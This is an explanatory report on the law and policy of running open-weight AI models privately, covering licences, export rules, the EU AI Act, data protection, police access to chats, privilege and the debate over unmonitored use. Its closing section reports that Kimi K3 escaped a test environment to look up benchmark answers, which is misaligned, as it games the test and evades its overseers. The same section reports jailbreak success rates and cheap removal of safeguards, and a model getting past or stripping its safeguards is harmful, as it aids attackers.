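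A developer that finds a licence breach can ask Hugging Face to remove the copy of the model hosted there, demand that the user comply, or sue. Suing a private person over use at home would cost far more than it could recover, and no such case is publicly known. A hobbyist who uses a model in a way its licence bans therefore has little to fear from the developer, though some banned uses are also crimes.

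### Published weights and US export rules

US export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad, or sharing some of it with foreigners inside the country. Under the regulation *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), the controls do not apply to unclassified software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". *Publicly Available*, guidance from the US physics laboratory SLAC, explains that this includes material posted on a public website. Someone in Chicago can therefore normally send a friend in Berlin a copy of a model from Hugging Face without an export licence.

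A model whose licence limits who may have a copy might not count as "published", because of the words "without restrictions". K3 is an easier case because its licence expressly allows redistribution. An altered version that someone keeps private is not "published". Sending it abroad would rarely need an export licence, but sending it to a country under US embargo might.

The US government has never specifically controlled open weights. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, created a category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The category covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it excluded open-weight models. The agency never enforced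 the rule. In November 2026, it formally withdrew the rule and removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Commerce Department has been much stricter with closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. An order like this would do little to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

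The US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### Chips and rented GPUs

Until November 2026, the US government generally did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert, traces this position to a 2009 official opinion. Under this position, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

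The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The agency scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The sixteen chips needed for the released version of Kimi K3 would reach about 2% of that threshold.

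The rule therefore does not cover a private person in the United States or Europe who rents a GPU, even to run a Chinese model. That person may still face more questions, because data centres now have to check who owns the companies they serve.

Buying a graphics card for use in the same country is not an export. The US government exempted chips for consumer applications in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But the fastest consumer cards exceed the export limits, and Nvidia sells a slower version of the RTX 5090 in China. A traveller who took the standard card to China might need a licence.

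The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US company. A group of friends in Singapore who wanted an H200 server could find that their supplier needs a licence. A small firm with a Chinese parent company faces the same problem almost anywhere, because the requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

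### Where Chinese models are off limits

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government had not acted on calls to put the models' developers on the Entity List over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already listed, but that does not stop Americans from downloading its published GLM models.

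Government devices face additional restrictions. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices, and Australia barred it from federal government devices. A US defence law passed in December 2025 also directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models out of its systems. Congress is considering wider bans for federal agencies and the military, but Zhou notes that these had not yet become law.

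Some of these bans name DeepSeek's app and others cover its models more broadly, so whether a copy running offline breaks a ban depends on the ban's wording. A civil servant would be unwise to rely on that distinction, since most government offices forbid unapproved software on work machines anyway. Texas also applies its rules to personal devices, including home computers, that employees use for state business.

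### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on those who develop and supply AI and on "deployers", who use it. The deployers' duties do not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs a model at home to help with a diary or a novel, or to ask about a diagnosis, therefore has nothing to register, document or report under the Act.

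Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open source models can skip the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify as open source if it restricts how people use the model or requires some of them to get a separate commercial licence. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 probably fail that test, which would deny Meta and Moonshot AI the exemption but would not affect a person who runs their models at home.

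People who modify a model can take on a developer's duties, but only if the modification uses a large amount of computing power. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold can be as low as a third of 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. An RTX 5090, which performs about 210 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, would take about five years at full speed to reach it. Training a small model further on one's own writing takes far less computing power than that, and quantisation takes even less.

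### Data protection at home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts a "purely personal or household activity", so people can give a self-hosted model their family's medical letters or a friend's emails for personal use without needing a legal basis, providing a privacy notice or answering access requests.

The EU's top court has limited the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who had put details about fellow church volunteers on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held the same for a home security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption therefore covers using a local model to summarise a neighbour's messages, but not publishing the summary online.

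The United Kingdom has kept the household exemption and has no equivalent of the AI Act. China's personal information law has a similar exemption, and the country's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A person in Shanghai can run Qwen at home, but might need a security assessment and registration with the authorities to offer it to the public.

### One person at home

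A person who downloads a model accepts, at most, the terms of its licence. Running or altering the model for private purposes adds no duties under the AI Act or the GDPR. Passing on a modified copy requires the notices in the table above.

The legal position changes when the data belongs to an employer. Suppose an employee copies a customer list onto a home computer and asks a local model to sort it. No AI company receives the list, but the employee has still moved the employer's data to a machine the employer does not control. Many employment contracts and security policies forbid this, whichever program the employee uses. The employer may also have to treat it as a data breach, and an employee who uses the data for their own purposes can become legally responsible for that data.

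A freelance translator or journalist has no employer's rules to break, but their work isn't covered by the GDPR's exemption for household activities. The GDPR applies as soon as they enter a client's or source's personal data, although EU countries provide exemptions for journalism.

### Five friends with a server

The five friends who run GLM-5 on a shared Mac Studio have little trouble with licences, because GLM-5 is released under the MIT licence. If they ran K3 instead, giving one another access might count as "Model as a Service" under its licence, but none of them is a business with $20 million in revenue.

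The household exemption probably also covers friends who share a server, as long as they use it privately. No leading case deals with a shared model, but a server used by a closed group of friends is much closer to a family photo album than to the public website in *Lindqvist*. Splitting the electricity bill should not change that.

Suppose one of the friends is a therapist and starts summarising patients' sessions on the server. Under the GDPR, the therapist is a "controller", the person who decides why and how to use the data, and the host becomes a "processor", who stores or processes it on the therapist's behalf. The two need a written contract that covers confidentiality, security and deletion. If someone breaks into the server, the host must tell the therapist without undue delay, and the therapist generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The host may not have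 agreed to any of this and may not even know about the patients, so the friends should decide early whether anyone can use the server for work.

Selling access to strangers would also turn the private arrangement into a small hosting business. The host would have to protect customers' data and might have duties under the AI Act.

### A small firm or clinic

A firm or clinic has duties from the start, even if the model runs on a computer in a locked office.

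1. **Choosing the model.** The licence must allow commercial use, which rules out MiniMax M2.7 without written permission. K3's licence exempts internal use but defines it narrowly, so sending a client a letter drafted with K3 falls outside the exemption. This rarely matters, because a law firm that does not sell access to the model is not a "Model as a Service" business, whatever its revenue.
2. **Entering clients' data.** Under the GDPR, the firm needs a legal basis, and it must tell clients how it uses their data, keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. Health data needs an additional justification, and a clinic will often have to assess the risks in writing first. Saved chats count too, so a patient who asks for a copy of their data may be entitled to what staff typed about them.
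3. **Involving outsiders.** A firm that rents a GPU or hires a technician with access to the data needs a contract covering data protection.
4. **Relying on the answers.** In the EU, a clinic that uses the model to draft letters has few duties under the AI Act. If it uses the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, that is a "high-risk" use. By giving a general model such a purpose, the clinic can take on the duties of a developer, including testing and documentation.

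Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A clinic planning such a use needs to check which date now applies. The delay would not affect its duties under the GDPR.

In the United States, most clinics fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A clinic that runs the model itself needs no contract with an AI company, but it still has to assess security risks, limit who can see records and log access to them. If it rents a server for patients' data, it needs a "business associate agreement" with the cloud company. Health department guidance from 2016 requires one even if the company stores only encrypted data and has no key. By the same reasoning, using a hardware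 enclave would not remove the need for the agreement. The department finalised changes to the privacy rules in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), so older compliance checklists may be out of date.

Professional confidentiality rules apply alongside data protection law and can be stricter. In Germany, a doctor or lawyer who reveals a client's secret without permission may be committing a crime. They may use outside technicians where necessary but must bind them to secrecy. Self-hosting makes compliance easier because it involves fewer outsiders.

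Self-hosting also removes one worry behind the American Bar Association's advice on client consent, since a downloaded model does not learn from what lawyers type into it. But a shared chat history could show one lawyer's notes to a colleague who must not see them, for example because the colleague used to represent the other side. A firm therefore needs separate accounts and limits on access, as it does for its ordinary files.

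Staff also need to know which machines they may use. A firm gains little from a private model in the office if an associate finds it too slow and processes a client's file on a gaming PC at home instead.

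## What police and courts can obtain, and liability for misuse

US police with a search warrant can usually obtain a conversation whether it is stored on a provider's servers, a host's servers or a home computer. The location affects who receives the warrant, how much text still exists and when the user finds out.

| | Provider | Open-weight host | Home machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What there is to find | Saved chats, and deleted ones for about 30 days or longer | Account and payment records; often no prompts | Whatever the chat program saved |
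| How US police get the text | A warrant served on the company | The same, if the host kept any text | A warrant to search the home, or the owner's consent |
| How an opponent in a lawsuit gets it | From the user, or by subpoena to the company | The same | From the user |
| When the user finds out | With OpenAI, usually before it discloses anything | Depends on the host | Usually when officers arrive |

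### Demands on companies

US investigators have three main legal tools. A subpoena is a formal demand for records that prosecutors can often issue without a judge's approval. A court order under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by online services, requires investigators to give a judge specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must describe what officers may look for.

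Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), in force since 1 January, any of the three can be enough for "non-content" data, such as account details. OpenAI discloses prompts and answers to US police only under a warrant or its equivalent. The demand must identify the account and the period it covers. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional reasons to wait. Police can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, then another 90, while they obtain a warrant. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish company handles requests, and Irish police need an order authorised by a judge.

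In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without any of these documents if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Officers must explain why they have no time to get a warrant. (This is separate from OpenAI's own referrals, in which the company contacts the police first.)

| OpenAI's government requests | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
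| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in eighteen months, though they still concern a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 shows that the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the same six months and provided data for both.

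An open-weight host can receive the same demands, but it cannot hand over prompts it never stored. A preservation request covers only data that already exists, so investigators who want a host to capture future prompts generally need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than a warrant.

Five friends who share a server have less legal protection than a hosting company's customers, because the Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosure only by services offered to the public. The Act does not stop the friend who keeps the machine from showing the others' chats to a police officer who simply asks.

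### Records held by someone else

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that customers could not reasonably expect privacy in cheques they gave a bank or phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily shared both with a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly, no chat on a provider's servers would have Fourth Amendment protection.

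The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited it. In *Carpenter* (2018), the court held that police normally need a warrant for a week or more of phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), it extended this to two hours of location data that Google had stored for a suspected bank robber. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. It also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy whenever they use an ordinary service on their phone.

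Chatbots do not come up in the ruling, and a chat is not location data. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, therefore combine *Chatrie* with *Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that police need a warrant for the content of emails held by a provider. The comparison is a good one because a prompt, like an email, is text that someone wrote and entrusted to a company. But some courts may not accept it. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that Pennsylvania's top court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

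OpenAI already asks for a warrant, but whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats still matters when police obtain them improperly. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel thought the Stored Communications Act's warrant rule could reasonably cover chats, though the Act's outdated definitions might lead a court to disagree. Even if the Act applies, it doesn't keep improperly obtained chats out of a trial, so a defendant would normally have to rely on the Fourth Amendment to exclude them.

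The law is clearer when the model runs on a computer at home. Police need a warrant to search a house for the computer unless someone with authority consents or another exception applies, such as an emergency. No third party holds the prompts and outputs, so the government cannot use the third-party doctrine to avoid the warrant requirement.

### Warrants for chatbot records

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI became public in Maine in autumn 2025. Investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover officer about ChatGPT conversations unrelated to the case, including a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant described the user by that prompt and ChatGPT's answers, and ordered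 OpenAI to supply the user's name, IP addresses and other account data.

The Congressional Research Service treats this as a possible "reverse" warrant, in which investigators start with a piece of data and ask a company whose it is. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted because investigators were looking for one particular person. A demand to identify everyone who had asked ChatGPT about a certain poison would raise much stronger objections. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that a warrant for the data of every phone near a crime scene was unconstitutionally general. *Chatrie* left open whether such warrants can be valid.

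If the Maine suspect had used a local model, OpenAI would have had no account to match with the prompt. Google's location data is a similar case. In July 2025, Google moved the data from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer warrants to identify which phones had been in an area. Self-hosting likewise keeps a provider from searching many people's prompts for the police, but it gives much less protection to someone the police have already identified.

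In *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in Manhattan refused in June 2026 to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a person charged with securities fraud. The defendant argued that the records included research for the defence. The judge did not decide whether that research was privileged, and the defendant can still raise the argument about particular items. If the defendant had used a local model, prosecutors would have sought a warrant for the computer instead. The defendant would probably have learned of that warrant only during the search, too late to ask a judge to stop it.

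Police can also read a user's chats with a hosted model without approaching the provider. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, officers said the suspect consented to a search of a phone and supplied the passcode. They found conversations in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. They could have read a chat history from a local model just as easily if it had been stored on the same phone.

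### The New York Times lawsuit

Courts can also order a company to keep chats for a lawsuit that doesn't involve most of its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems. On 13 May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected in a June filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), that the order was unprecedented and disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people.

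OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers without a zero-retention agreement. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It did not affect zero-retention prompts, because OpenAI had never stored them.

The two sides later agreed to end the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of named websites. A chat that an American user deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore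 still exist more than a year later.

The news organisations also asked to read some of the logs, first requesting 120 million conversations and then accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. The magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and the district judge upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that both judges considered users' privacy and found enough protection in the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order limiting who could use the material.

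In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked for penalties against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

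These orders would not have reached conversations with a local model, because OpenAI would never have received the chats. To obtain them, the news organisations would have had to identify self-hosters one by one and persuade a court that each person's chats were relevant. This is the clearest case in which self-hosting would have changed the outcome, and the protection matters most to people who have done nothing to attract a court's attention. A hosting provider that stored no prompts would have offered similar protection.

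### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice the client is seeking. The related work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two US courts reached different results on chats with an AI.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

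Rakoff (2026), the judge in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim for several reasons:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege.
2. The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice. Because he used it on his own initiative, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any, and not whether he later shared its answers with his lawyers. If the lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might have counted as their agent.
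4. The documents were not work product because no lawyer had prepared or requested them, and they did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

The judge added that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. The second reason is the most disputed. In *Public AI Use Not Privileged*, the law firm Steptoe finds that reason hard to reconcile with the common practice of treating emails to lawyers as privileged even though they pass through other companies' servers.

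A local model would not have prevented the search, since the agents took the documents from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. But it would have removed the second reason and the waiver, because no outside company would have received the text. Rakoff also distinguished the documents from private notes that a client prepares for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared their contents with Claude. That distinction would be much weaker for a program running on Heppner's own computer. The other reasons would still apply, though, so Heppner would probably have lost anyway.

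In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, the plaintiff had no lawyer, and the companies she was suing demanded "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools". Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports that the judge refused the demand. He considered the chats part of her own thinking about the case, and people who represent themselves can claim work product protection (Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*). She won this dispute without using a local model, though one would have made her argument even simpler.

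The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Heppner had lawyers while Warner was acting as her own lawyer. Neither ruling depended mainly on whose computer ran the model. A lawyer who uses a local model to prepare a client's case has a stronger claim than Heppner did, because a lawyer is doing the work and no provider sees it.

### Demands for a home machine's records

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, including saved chats with a local model, wherever they are stored. In a dispute between business partners, for example, one could ask for every chat in which the other discussed ending the partnership. The owner can object that a request is too broad or covers privileged material, but can't refuse on the grounds of the files being on a home computer alone.

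Even when a provider stores the chats, litigants usually get them from the user. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas but may object if the requesting party has not first tried to get the records from their opponent. It also warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, phone number or IP address alone.

People can generally delete their own files until they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit or investigation in which the files would matter. In US federal civil cases, if someone then fails to take reasonable steps to preserve the files and they cannot be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the person meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable to them, or decide the case against them.

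Deleting a local model's saved chats can also be a crime, under the same rules that apply to letters and ChatGPT histories. Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun. In England and Wales, destroying evidence can amount to perverting the course of justice.

### Compelled decryption

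A provider can read its users' chats and hand them over to police or a court without the users' passwords. When police seize an encrypted home computer, they may need its owner's help to unlock it.

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment says nobody can be forced to testify against themselves. Courts disagree about whether this covers unlocking a device. The top courts of Pennsylvania (2019) and Indiana (2020) sided with suspects because revealing or entering a password communicates what is in the suspect's mind. The top courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey allowed the state to force suspects to unlock devices if it could already prove that they knew the password. The US Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2021.

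Federal appeals courts have also split over whether police can force someone to unlock a device with a fingerprint. One upheld a forced thumbprint unlock in 2024, and another found one unconstitutional in 2025. A person who refuses a lawful decryption order can be jailed for contempt. A former Philadelphia police officer spent more than four years in custody for refusing to decrypt hard drives, until an appeals court ruled in 2020 that the limit in such a case was 18 months.

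In the UK, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police with the right authorisation, usually from a judge, order someone to hand over an encryption key or put data into readable form. Knowingly refusing is an offence that carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The offence can cover passwords that a court in Pennsylvania could not make someone reveal. In 2008, the Court of Appeal upheld the use of these orders against two suspects who argued that complying would incriminate them.

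### Crimes committed with a local model

Guilt for most crimes depends on what a person does and intends, not on the computer used. A fraudster who sends fake invoices is guilty of fraud whether ChatGPT, a rented model or a model on a home PC wrote them. Breaking into someone's computer with code from a local model is also a crime, and the model's lack of a filter is not a defense.

A threat usually has to be communicated to be a crime. The Florida woman who told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office is charged under a law on threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them, and Anthropic's reviewers could see hers. If she had typed the same words into a model on a disconnected laptop, that part of the offence would probably have been missing. Sending the words to the sheriff would have been a crime wherever she wrote them, and private chats can still be evidence that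 someone was planning an attack.

Making sexual images of children is a crime even if the person who makes them never shares them. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, to produce thousands of such images, and alleged that he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy. Running an image model locally does not hide what its user later sends through a monitored service, and the investigation began after Instagram reported his account for distributing images. Investigators then searched his laptop and, according to prosecutors, found images and evidence of the prompts.

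In February 2025, the judge dismissed one charge, for possessing obscene images in his home. A 1969 Supreme Court decision protects private possession of obscene material, and the judge applied it to images that do not show real children. The production and distribution charges remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The protection comes from privacy in the home, not from the use of a local model, and it does not cover images of real children. English law has no such exception. It treats generating a realistic indecent image of a child as making an indecent "pseudo-photograph", which carries up to ten years in prison.

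The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition of an image generator includes programs and electronic data, so it can cover model weights that someone has retrained for this purpose, even if the owner never generates an image. An ordinary image model does not meet the definition merely because someone could misuse it.

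Older British laws take a similar approach to fraud and hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess a program or data for use in fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or obtain a tool intending to use it to break into computers. Someone who adapts a language model to write scam messages could be committing an offence under the Fraud Act, but a novelist with an unmodified copy of the same model has committed neither offence.

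Part-ownership of a shared server does not normally, by itself, make someone guilty of another member's crime. If one of the five friends uses GLM-5 to write threats to a former partner, the other four are generally accomplices only if they know about it and intend to help. Police with a warrant can still seize the machine as evidence, along with everyone's chats, and may keep it for months.

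## The dispute over unmonitored use and proposals to restrict it

Criminal law applies to people who run models at home, but the police usually need someone else to tell them about a crime or a plan. A provider can notice a plan while the user is still typing it. People disagree about how much that early notice improves safety and whether it justifies reading everyone's prompts.

### The case against unmonitored use

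A provider can block an answer, ban the user, call the police and, once it discovers a new kind of abuse, tighten its filters for everyone. Nobody does this for a self-hosted model. OpenAI failed to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but without monitoring the account would not have been flagged at all.

Monitoring has also interrupted capable attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have seen the attack.

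Open-weight models are now good enough at hacking for unmonitored use to matter, and government institutes have begun to test them. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined K3 with a benchmark that measures how often a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. In September, the US institute called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

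Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level in cyber ability with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This gives providers and their customers about half a year to fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar skill.

The safeguards on these models are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an earlier official test had a similar result. In September 2025, the US institute reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared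 with 8% for American models.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards entirely, which the House Homeland Security Committee says takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Even strong safeguards would only delay a determined self-hoster, so the results above matter most for copies that a host runs, where the trained safeguards may be the only protection.

The model itself can also misbehave. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A provider that sees many customers' agents may spot such behaviour and correct it for all of them, while a self-hoster who leaves an agent running overnight may never notice it.

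### Where the attackers' models were running

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used agent programs designed for testing an organisation's own defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to such programs running on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

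In the same warning, the NCSC reported that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI has mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

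The evidence is also very recent. British officials warned of a surge in newly discovered flaws when they launched the NCSC's annual review at the start of November, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

In a more serious case in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

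None of this establishes that the attackers were self-hosting. Someone who uses a DeepSeek model may be paying DeepSeek, paying an open-weight host, renting a GPU, running the model on their own machine or using a stranger's hijacked server. Zenity Labs found attackers using hijacked servers in the spring. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's warning sell access to models that somebody else hosts, so this part of the problem results from inadequate account checks at hosted services.

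Nobody has published a count that separates these routes. Cost suggests that much of the misuse involved hosted models, because paying per token is far cheaper than buying hardware for all but the heaviest users, and a criminal with a stolen card doesn't even pay that. But an attacker who worries about logs has good reason to spend more.

Known cases of threats and planned violence mostly involve ChatGPT and Claude, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for such cases. Misuse of a self-hosted model is usually discovered only through something the user does elsewhere. The case against Steven Anderegg, for example, began with a report from Instagram. The public record therefore provides very little evidence of how much harm self-hosters cause, although it does support the claim that open-weight models have made cyberattacks cheaper.

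### The case for leaving private use alone

Defenders of self-hosting want people to be free to talk to a model unmonitored, just as they are free to write diaries, read about murder and draft angry letters they never send. In most countries, nobody considers it dangerous that those activities go unobserved. Defenders also cite professional confidentiality.

Monitoring also harms innocent people. Most of the conversations that even an accurate filter flags are harmless, and police visited a South Korean man who had threatened Anthropic in a fit of temper, despite human review. Extending monitoring to every host would lead to more such visits, and companies much smaller than OpenAI would probably review conversations less carefully.

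A third argument is that if only a few companies may run capable models, those companies and the governments that regulate them decide who can use the models and what they can ask. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. A government that jails its critics could require providers to report dissidents as easily as attackers, and a downloaded model would give those dissidents an alternative.

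Open weights can help defenders too. Moonshot AI argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, gave trusted defenders early access to a powerful closed model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A small company outside such a programme can use only models that are open to everyone.

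It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The NCSC's David Chismon recently warned that attackers would probably benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. But AI is also speeding up repairs. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Patches protect only the organisations that install them, so a hospital with old, neglected machines could be worse off even as software in general gets safer.

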